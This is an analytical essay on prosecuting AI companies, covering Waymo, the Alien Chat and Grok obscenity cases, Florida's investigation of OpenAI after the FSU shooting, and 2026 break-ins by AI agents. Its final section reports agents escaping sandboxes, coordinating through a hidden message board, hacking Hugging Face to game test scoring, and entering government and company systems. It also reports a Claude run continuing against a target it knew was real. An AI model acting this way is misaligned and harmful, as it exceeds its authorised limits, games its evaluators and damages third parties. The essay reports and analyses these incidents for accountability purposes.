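The federal inquiries into Waymo are regulatory, but they would matter a great deal in a criminal case if one of its cars killed a child while passing a stopped bus. A prosecutor could use Waymo's correspondence with the Austin school district to show what the company knew, without having to pool what different employees knew. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November 2025 that software updates were in place, and the district replied that five violations had happened since then, according to School Bus Fleet. Some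 of the five may have come before Waymo finished the update on 17 November, but the district reported further violations after the recall. Waymo also refused the district's request to suspend service around schools while children were arriving and leaving, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo's best defence would be that it believed the update had worked. A manager who sincerely thinks that engineers have fixed a fault is not being reckless about it. Each violation that Waymo has learned of since December 2025 weakens this defence, unless the company can show that it investigated the violation and had good reason to keep the cars on the road.

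## Sexual content from Alien Chat and Grok

School districts could count Waymo's school bus violations one at a time because there were only a few dozen. A popular chatbot can produce more bad outputs than that in a minute, and often only the user sees them. A Shanghai court convicted the developers of a companion app, Alien Chat, partly based on a sample of users' chats. Paris prosecutors are investigating the social network X over sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok.

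### The Alien Chat prosecution

Alien Chat offered young people intimate company and emotional support from AI characters. Its developers, whom some Chinese newspapers call Wang and Li (pseudonyms), began work in May 2023 and released the app that June. They connected it to existing foreign language models without a security assessment or registration. They steered the models with a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

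Zhang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the trial court took phrases in the prompt, such as "explicit sexual content is allowed", as proof of intent. The developers reviewed the characters' background stories, but not users' messages or the model's replies. They also published a ranking of popular characters and rewarded their creators.

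By April 2024 the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had taken about 3.6 million yuan (roughly $500,000) in fees. That month police arrested Wang and Li after a user reported the app, and the service stopped. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted them of producing obscene material for profit. One received a four-year prison sentence and the other 18 months.

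Both defendants were individuals, although a Shanghai-based company had created the app, according to China Daily. The court could therefore look directly at what the two developers had written and what they meant by it, without needing a rule for attributing one person's crime to a company.

Liu (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, traces how the alleged offence changed during the case against Wang. Police opened the case as illegal use of an information network, but detained Wang for producing obscene material. Prosecutors charged Wang with disseminating it instead, and the trial court convicted Wang of producing it. On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court gave its final ruling on the developers' appeal. It convicted both developers of producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and left their sentences unchanged.

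The addition is odd, because the trial court had accepted that one-to-one chats lacked the features of dissemination. Reporters learned of the ruling from a defendant's family and a defence lawyer, who did not explain it. Perhaps the judges thought delivering obscene text to thousands of paying customers spreads it, even if each customer sees only their own chats. On that view, the number of users would help to establish the offence as well as its seriousness.

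### What 3,618 chats out of 12,495 can prove

Investigators drew 150 paying users at random and examined 12,495 segments of their chats. They classed 3,618 segments (29%), from 141 of the users, as obscene, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案二审宣判* (2026).

The number of users is the stronger evidence. If the sample was properly random, the share of all paying users with at least one obscene chat was very probably between 89% and 97%, or more than 21,000 people. With that many users involved, the developers could not plausibly blame a few unusual customers who had got around the rules.

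The 29% figure for obscene segments is less reliable. One person's chats tend to resemble each other, so 12,495 segments from 150 people provide much less information than the same number from 12,495 people. The 141 users had about 26 obscene segments each on average, but if ten of them had 200 each, those ten would account for more than half of the total. The share also depends on how investigators divided the conversations, since a long explicit exchange could count as one segment or as twenty.

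Neither figure describes the whole app, because the sample left out the roughly 92,000 registered users who did not pay. People who pay for a companion app may well want sexual content more than people who try it for free.

The Xuhui district police decided which segments were obscene, which is a weakness because the police are on the prosecution's side and a companion app produces a lot of borderline flirtation. The usual remedy is to have a second group classify some of the same segments without seeing the first group's answers. Disagreement over borderline segments could change the 29% figure by several percentage points, but obscene segments would still be common.

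These doubts probably made little difference to the verdict. The trial court found that the quantity of obscene material, the number of members and the proceeds were all far above the threshold for a crime. The 3,618 segments were presumably enough to exceed the threshold for quantity, without any estimate for the other 23,850 paying users.

For a general-purpose chatbot, however, the share would matter much more than the count. If one chat in 28,000 went wrong, a chatbot with 100 million chats a day would also produce about 3,600 obscene ones, and this could happen despite serious efforts to prevent it. When nearly a third of sampled chats are obscene, the developers either want this or have stopped caring.

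### Whether the developers or the users produced it

The sample shows how often Alien Chat's users received obscene text, but not why. Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, based much of the defence on that uncertainty. He argued that Wang had edited the prompt only to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. He said that the foreign models of the time readily produced pornography anyway, and that users had led the conversations in that direction.

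Wang's explanation of the prompt is hard to believe. Zhou himself said that it told the model to expect "explicit sexual content", according to South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The argument about causes is better, because every reply depended on the underlying model, the developers' prompt and the user's messages, and any of these could have been the main cause.

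Zhou asked for an experiment to test whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to obscene output. The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 to consider expert evidence and sat again in May. Asking whether a prompt necessarily leads to obscene output is too strict a test, because language models vary their answers and almost no prompt produces the same kind of reply every time. An instruction can still cause a great deal of obscene text by making it more likely.

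A fairer experiment would send users' opening messages from the sample to the same model many times, first with the developers' prompt and then with an ordinary prompt for a friendly companion. If the obscene share stayed near 29% with the ordinary prompt, that would support the defence. If it fell to 2%, the developers' prompt would be responsible for most of the obscene content, even though users had asked for it. The experiment would also need to use the 2023 versions of the models, because newer ones may refuse more often.

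Even a result in Wang's favour would not settle whether the developers were at fault, because they chose models that they could have replaced and did not check the output. Someone who knows that a model tends to produce pornography, and then tells it that pornography is welcome, shares the blame for what it produces.

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that the developers had provided a tool and at most helped users make obscene content, and that punishing the helpers was questionable when nobody had charged the users. The trial court found that the developers had played a decisive role in producing the content. It also cited China's interim rules on generative AI, which make a service provider responsible as the producer of what its system generates. Those rules date from August 2023, two months after the app's release and eight months before the arrests.

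Zhou also thought that criminal law was the wrong way to deal with a start-up that had not built the underlying model, and that the authorities should have started with a warning or a suggestion to fix the app. China has an offence of refusing to correct a problem after an official order, but the offences considered in this case do not require an earlier order. A warning would have given the developers a chance to stop, though they may not have learned anything from it, since they had written the prompt themselves.

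### A second Chinese case and inflated counts

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, has since dealt with a case involving much larger numbers. A programmer named Zheng and five others removed a model's safeguards and sold sexual chats and images through a service they launched in January 2025. The service generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Investigators examined a random sample of 12,500 still images and all of the animated ones. The authorities classed over 9,000 of the sampled still images and over 5,000 of the animated ones as obscene, according to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026).

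That is at least 72% of the sampled still images, which suggests more than 260,000 obscene images in all. This sample is better suited to estimating a total than the Alien Chat sample, because investigators sampled images directly from everything the service had made instead of starting with a group of customers.

Here too the defendants pointed out that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over the output. This reasoning is good where developers have deliberately turned a general model into a pornographic one, but it would be much weaker if a user had spent hours defeating safeguards the developer had tried to make work.

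The six received prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. The longer sentence in the Alien Chat case was slightly heavier, although investigators there had identified far fewer obscene items. One likely reason is that Alien Chat took about twenty times as much money from its users.

Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the Yuyao case, warned that applying the old scale mechanically to the totals would overstate the crime, because AI can produce obscene items in bulk at a click. A printer who made 260,000 obscene pictures would have needed paper, staff and a distributor. Zhu said courts should discount numbers that the technology inflates, and should distinguish mass production from making items on request, and public circulation from private exchanges.

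### The French investigation of X and Grok

The Paris investigation began in early 2025 after members of parliament complained about X (Morales, 2026, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*). At first it concerned alleged abuse of the platform's algorithms and fraudulent data. On 2 January 2026 two members, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, contacted prosecutors about sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) that Grok was making without the subjects' consent and posting on X. Prosecutors added the images to the existing case. They said the offence carried up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine (itmania.hu, *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*).

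On 3 February French police and Europol, the European police agency, searched X's Paris office. By then the investigation also covered Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of far-right extremist content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk, X's owner, for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear.

On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that it had opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. It asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, and three companies (X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings) under formal investigation. Under French procedure, being placed under formal investigation makes someone an official suspect, but it is not a finding of guilt and need not lead to a trial. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation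 into Elon Musk and X* (2026) adds that if those named ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would have the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

Musk had denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation "politically motivated". Prosecutors added the deepfakes about six months later, so his denial does not address the allegations about Grok. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that in late August 2026 Johanna Brousse, the head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book due out that September. The judges had apparently not done so by then.

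The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child pornography. In French law, complicity means knowingly helping someone else commit a crime, so prosecutors need to establish what people at the companies knew and what they did about it, as well as showing that Grok produced illegal images.

### Counting Grok's images

The January complaint concerned several thousand deepfakes, so the problem was more than a single freak output. But the complaint doesn't give a rate, and several thousand would be far more alarming out of 20,000 image requests than out of 100 million. The figure also isn't a reliable total, because people mostly notice and report the images that spread.

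Outside researchers could do better by sampling Grok's public posts at random and having several people classify the images. That would give a rate for Grok's posts on X but miss images that users generate privately. The classifiers would also have to make difficult guesses about the age of the people shown and whether they had consented. Investigators with access to the company's logs could include private material, as the Chinese police did, but they would still have to guess about age and consent.

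The number of reports a company files is an even poorer guide, because a large number could mean that the company has a serious problem or that it looks hard for one. In November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon brought civil suits against X Corp and SpaceX, which had bought xAI that February. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a Wired story, they allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation but left out so much information that the clearing house could not act on 90% of them. If true, the allegation suggests that xAI knew about many suspect images and did little to help anyone trace them.

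### Response to notice

Alien Chat's developers had written that sexual content was welcome, so the trial court could infer intent without asking how they had reacted to complaints. The case against X depends much more on how the company reacted. A University of Passau team led by the computer scientist Steffen Herbold studied the same question in German law. The university's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* reports that technology companies can face prosecution there if they tolerate such abuse.

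X had notice of the deepfakes by early January 2026, when prosecutors publicly added them to the case. The most useful evidence would be the rate of illegal images per thousand requests before and after that date, and the dates when engineers changed Grok's safeguards. If a service makes a million images a day and cuts the illegal share from 50 in a thousand to one in a thousand within three days, it will still produce 1,000 illegal images on the fourth day. Those images would not prove that the company had ignored the problem. A rate of 40 in a thousand a month later would be much stronger evidence that it had.

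Even a falling rate can be misleading, because it may drop when users lose interest or when the company has refused millions of harmless requests. Investigators would therefore also need to test the same requests on the old and new versions.

Internal instructions may matter as much as the rate. The American complaints cite safety guidance that instructed Grok to presume good faith and said the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. The attorneys general allege that the companies deliberately kept safeguards weak to attract users to a lagging product. The guidance is more ambiguous than Alien Chat's prompt, since a company might write it to stop a chatbot from refusing innocent requests. It would look much worse if managers had kept it after learning what users were doing with Grok.

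xAI has tried to put the responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a user whom it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). The suit may be justified, and it is some evidence that xAI had safeguards to get round. But the Passau researchers' university describes a short, seemingly harmless command as enough to turn a public photo into a revealing image. Where that is all it takes, a company can hardly blame users for defeating its safeguards.

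## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

In the Alien Chat and Grok cases, prosecutors objected to the content the chatbots produced. Florida's investigation of OpenAI concerns mostly ordinary answers, on subjects such as ammunition and busy times on campus, that may have helped a user commit murder. The shooting was the user's crime, so prosecutors must connect the company to it.

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee and wounded six other people. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner. On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that state prosecutors had reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT and opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said Ikner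 had asked what type of gun to use, what ammunition went with it and when he would encounter more people on campus.

The state gave more detail when it sued OpenAI that June. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), Ikner asked how many people he would need to kill to become notorious. ChatGPT answered in part that an attack at "an elementary school or major college" could get national coverage with fewer victims. He also asked when the student union was busiest. Less than a day before the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU. Minutes before the attack, ChatGPT explained how to operate his Glock handgun. Some of these allegations come from a lawsuit by a victim's widow.

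According to The Daily Wire, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had only supplied facts that were already public and had not encouraged the attack.

### What the subpoenas asked for

Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), prosecutors demanded the company's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on cooperating with the police, including when to report a possible crime. The request covered March 2024 to 17 April 2026, a year after the shooting, and included the date of every policy change. Prosecutors also asked for organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT employees on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting.

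Prosecutors need to find a guilty person, since ChatGPT can't be one, and the charts and lists would help them identify who made the relevant decisions. The policy dates would show whether OpenAI changed its rules after the shooting. But the published list of requests does not include test results, staff emails or records of earlier conversations about violence, the documents most likely to show what anyone at OpenAI knew. Prosecutors may have asked for those since.

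### Whether one conversation could be enough

Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a principal, as guilty as the person who carries it out, if someone commits or attempts the crime. Florida's standard jury instruction requires that the helper consciously intended the crime to take place and said or did something that was meant to, and did, encourage, assist or advise the offender.

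If Ikner had texted all his questions to a friend, the friend would already have answered questions about notoriety, the student union and a mass shooting at FSU by the time he explained how the Glock worked. A jury could infer that the friend wanted to help. But he might also have foolishly mistaken the questions for morbid curiosity, in which case he would not be a principal. Uthmeier's claim therefore seems too strong even for a human.

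The same case is much harder to make against OpenAI. The state does not allege that any employee read Ikner's messages before the attack. The people who trained the model, decided what it should refuse to answer and wrote the policy on contacting the police did so earlier, for all users, and presumably had never heard of Ikner. The case would require that at least one of them wanted a crime like this to happen. Wanting to release a product quickly despite the danger is at most recklessness, which is a less culpable mental state.

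OpenAI's reply is stronger on intent than on assistance. Lending a burglar a crowbar helps him even though every hardware shop sells crowbars, and the jury instruction covers assistance and advice as well as encouragement. But ChatGPT gives the same public information to hunters, novelists and worried parents, so it is hard to argue that anyone at OpenAI meant it to help a murderer.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed despite the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A single set of murders was enough because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it intended the book to assist criminals. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow in the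 civil suit over the FSU shooting told a federal court the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

One conversation would be stronger evidence if someone at OpenAI had read it before the attack. An employee who saw where Ikner's questions were leading and left the account open would have known about the danger. Even then, prosecutors would have to prove that the employee wanted the attack to happen, not just that they failed to stop it.

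### What a pattern could prove

More incidents would do little to support the theory that OpenAI was a principal to murder, because that theory, like the failed case against FedEx, depends on intent.

A pattern of incidents would be more useful for a charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence, although Uthmeier's announcement cited only the law on principals. In Florida, culpable negligence includes a course of conduct that the defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, was likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Earlier incidents could help prove this even if no one at OpenAI wanted a shooting.

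Ramsden and Loring (2026) suggest in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* that prosecutors may be looking for the kind of evidence that recently persuaded a New Mexico jury to find Meta liable in a civil case about harm to children. The evidence was that Meta knew of specific, continuing harms, was repeatedly warned about particular failures in its safety systems, and kept the design choices that were responsible. Prosecutors would have to prove a similar history at OpenAI beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the New Mexico jury applied.

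Prosecutors would also face two difficulties that the Meta comparison doesn't resolve. OpenAI could argue that Ikner's decision to shoot people, not ChatGPT's answers, caused the deaths. It is also unclear what "likely" means for a product with hundreds of millions of users. A weakness in ChatGPT may be very unlikely to get anyone killed in a given conversation, yet quite likely to contribute to a death over a year. Prosecutors would want the jury to consider the risk over the whole year, while OpenAI would want it to consider the risk in a single conversation.

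### What OpenAI knew before the shooting

The FSU shooting happened on 17 April 2025, so only information that had reached OpenAI by then could have given it notice of the danger. The state's complaint lists many deaths and attacks linked to ChatGPT, but most of them came later.

The closest earlier event was on 1 January 2025, when Matthew Livelsberger detonated a vehicle outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The state says ChatGPT had given him information on explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI knew about this case, because the police disclosed his use of ChatGPT within days and the company commented publicly. It therefore had about 15 weeks' notice that someone planning an attack could get useful answers by asking factual questions. However, it would be difficult to show from this case alone that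 another attack was likely.

OpenAI also had notice from its own testing. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, the company wrote that unsafe input might lead the model to produce undesirable content, such as "giving advice on committing crimes". The state argues that OpenAI has therefore known about the danger for years. That is true in a general sense, but OpenAI was also trying to reduce the weakness it described. A prosecutor would need to know how often the version that Ikner used still gave such advice, and who at OpenAI had seen the results.

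In its complaint, the state emphasizes internal warnings about the GPT-4o model, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It alleges that the company replaced months of safety testing with a one-week evaluation to launch a day before Google released a competing model, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who asked for more time. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote publicly that month that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

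These warnings came early enough, but they were about rushed testing and the company's general priorities, not people using ChatGPT to plan shootings. They are more like a general warning that PG&E neglected its power lines than the mark its workers put on the pine tree that started the Zogg Fire. The state's complaint also names five people who used GPT-4o, but Ikner is not one of them. He may well have used it, since it was ChatGPT's default model at the time, but prosecutors would have to prove that. The state also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but this does not help prove that he knew about this particular danger.

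A company may not learn of an event when it happens. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, six days before the FSU shooting, but his parents did not sue until that August. His death could count as notice for the FSU case only if OpenAI's own monitoring had brought his conversations to someone's attention before the shooting.

### British Columbia and other later events

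In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, according to the complaint. The attack came ten months after the FSU shooting, so it cannot show what OpenAI knew before FSU. OpenAI has said that it banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 over violent content and decided then not to alert the police. That decision came two months after the FSU shooting, so it does not count as notice either.

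It could matter a great deal in a case about Tumbler Ridge, because people at OpenAI had considered this user about eight months before the attack. That knowledge is as specific as the mark on the pine tree. OpenAI's best answer would be that it had closed the account and seen no sign of an imminent attack. In a case about any attack after February 2026, Tumbler Ridge would also have put OpenAI on notice that closing a dangerous user's account may not be enough.

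The state's other examples include three cases that came after the FSU shooting. One man killed his mother after ChatGPT agreed that she might be poisoning him, and another killed his wife after coming to believe that robots were taking over the world. In the third case, two graduate students at the University of South Florida died in 2026, and the suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT how to dispose of bodies.

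The killings that involved delusions would not necessarily form a pattern with the FSU shooting even if they had come earlier. In those killings, ChatGPT allegedly agreed with beliefs it should have challenged. At FSU and in Las Vegas, it allegedly answered factual questions without recognising, or without acting on, what the user was planning. OpenAI could fix one fault without fixing the other, and a prosecutor who wants to prove that somebody ignored a known fault needs cases that share it.

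Later events can still help explain an earlier one. If OpenAI added a safeguard within a few weeks of a later attack, a prosecutor could argue that it could have done so before FSU, as Uber could perhaps have monitored its backup drivers before the Tempe crash. Tests can serve the same purpose. In May 2026 a *Mother Jones* journalist simulated planning a mass shooting on a free account. When he asked what kind of rifle to use, referring to school shootings, ChatGPT recommended one that "could be a great choice for your needs". The test is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in April 2025, but it suggests that the company had not reliably fixed the problem more than a year after FSU. After the article appeared, OpenAI could hardly say that it was unaware of the problem.

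### The civil suit and the request to stop new models

On 1 June 2026 Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County, alleging deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence and defective design. OpenAI already faced more than 20 lawsuits over harm allegedly linked to ChatGPT, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to the state court in September.

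The civil claims require the state to prove much less than a murder charge would. Florida's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted a user to commit a crime, or even realised that one might. In its gross negligence claim, however, the state accuses the company of "conscious disregard" for people's lives and safety. If it can prove that with documents from the civil case, it will have much of what it needs to prove recklessness in a criminal one.

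On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one at the AI company Hugging Face, and a news report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) describes these as "a wave of incidents".

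Citing recent incidents is reasonable in a request for an injunction, because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm and the court doesn't have to decide what OpenAI knew in April 2025. But agents that break into computer systems have little in common with a chatbot that answers a student's questions about a handgun. The agent incidents add almost nothing to the criminal case over FSU, although they are relevant to whether OpenAI should build more capable models.

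By early December 2026, Uthmeier had not announced charges against OpenAI or any of its executives over the shooting, and no ruling on the injunction had been reported.

### A proposed crime that needs only one event

On 8 September Uthmeier also proposed a law that would make companies criminally liable when their AI systems take part in crimes. The law would cover businesses that own, control or distribute an AI system, including those with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Penalties could include fines, restitution to victims and court-ordered monitoring. WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* reports that a court could also suspend a company's business in the state.

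A single event would apparently be enough to make a company liable under Uthmeier's proposal. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* summarises it as applying when a company's product "participates in a crime", with no minimum number of incidents. Uthmeier's office did not release the full text when he announced the proposal, so the final wording could be narrower.

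The most important missing detail is what counts as participating. A chatbot that tells a bank robber when the next bus leaves has contributed something to the robbery, but few people would want to convict its maker for that. The bill could prevent such convictions by requiring that the company knew of the danger or lacked reasonable safeguards. Uthmeier seems to regard the company's knowledge as important. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that when he announced the proposal, he said his office was looking into how much executives knew about the crimes and how involved they were.

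Florida could not use the new law against OpenAI over the FSU shooting, because the US Constitution forbids states to punish conduct under a criminal law passed after the conduct took place. The proposal may be a sign that Uthmeier doubts whether the existing law on principals covers AI companies, though he could just want a clearer offence for future cases.

### The prosecutors' letters of December 2026

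On 3 December a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies, asking them to do more to stop people from using chatbots to plan gun violence. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 prosecutors signed the letters, including all five New York City district attorneys.

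They asked the companies to block information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun. They want the chatbot to switch to a crisis mode when a user interested in firearms shows violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in that mode even if the user calls the conversation a role play. They also want people to review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams, and companies to publish and audit their firearm safety policies. They noted that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when a user indicates a plan to harm others.

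These letters are likely to be useful evidence if a similar attack happens in 2027. An executive who has read one can't easily say she never thought of the danger, and the senders include people who could bring the charges. The letters also give each company notice of incidents at its competitors. For example, Google and OpenAI have also received a letter citing the 2024 suicide of a 14-year-old Florida boy after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot.

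But the letters are only requests, and a company that turns one down for a good reason is not reckless. The request to alert the police is the hardest to judge. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a week, ten of them are planning a shooting, and the company's software flags all ten but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. The list would then include about 10,000 innocent people, and sending all of it to the police would be useless and a serious invasion of privacy. But a large AI company can easily afford to pay people to read 10,000 conversations a week, so a company that received the letter and still had nobody reading them would find that much harder to justify than not sending the list to the police.

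## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In the Florida State University case, a person committed the crime, and prosecutors are trying to connect OpenAI to it. In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI developers disclosed break-ins that no person had ordered. Their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) had entered other organisations' computers during testing or training. The dates when each break-in happened and when someone at the company found out matter more to a prosecutor than the order of the disclosures, which came so quickly that they soon looked like a pattern.

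### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it used only internally. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure what they could do without them. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the public internet.

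Some of the test tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that could not solve theirs looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July they began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They then used a security flaw in that server, unknown to OpenAI at the time, to get onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the tests, found some of its users' login credentials exposed online, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator-level access to part of those systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

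OpenAI invited two outside groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the tests were scored so they could fool the scoring program. Agents joined even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

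Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day that its own agents were probably responsible, and made a public announcement on 21 July.

### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

OpenAI's report also gives dates for several earlier warning signs:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
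- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to move around OpenAI's network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July another alert followed after the agents' activity had knocked the server out. Responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline that day, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found.
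- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

A prosecutor would probably look hardest at the decision to resume, which a person made two days after responders had found a serious compromise of the server. OpenAI could answer, much as Waymo could about its school bus update, that it had fixed every flaw it knew of and that the agents got out through a different one. That answer is less convincing than Waymo's, because fixing particular flaws does little to contain agents that are good at finding new ones, and the test was meant to measure how good they were at it.

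OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the message board's existence or significance in early July. If so, one team knew some of the facts in May and the responders knew others in June, and a prosecutor would again have to rely on the weak theory of collective knowledge. But this is OpenAI's own account of its staff. METR and Redwood studied the agents, mainly through transcripts from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation among the matters they did not examine. Prosecutors would need staff messages and testimony to find out who knew what.

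### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told Claude each time that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open.

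In four of the six runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In the fifth run, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the sixth, it broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted its hacking tests the same day, and started telling the three affected organisations on 27 July.

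No Claude model had to break out of anything, and Claude treated its targets as part of the exercise for most of each run. But in the four runs against the same company, it eventually recognised that the target was real and carried on.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Meta, too, blamed a mistake by Irregular that had given the model internet access, CTV News reported. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Google had made a similar disclosure by late September.

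The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the institute had deliberately given its agent internet access, so the agent did not escape. The agent created fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to try to get real people to run malicious software. The institute's monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

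### Government systems

OpenAI's agents had also entered government systems. On 19 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later.

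Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach later that month and called it "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A few days later it disclosed a break-in at another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). At a US Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley also cited recent attacks on the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026).

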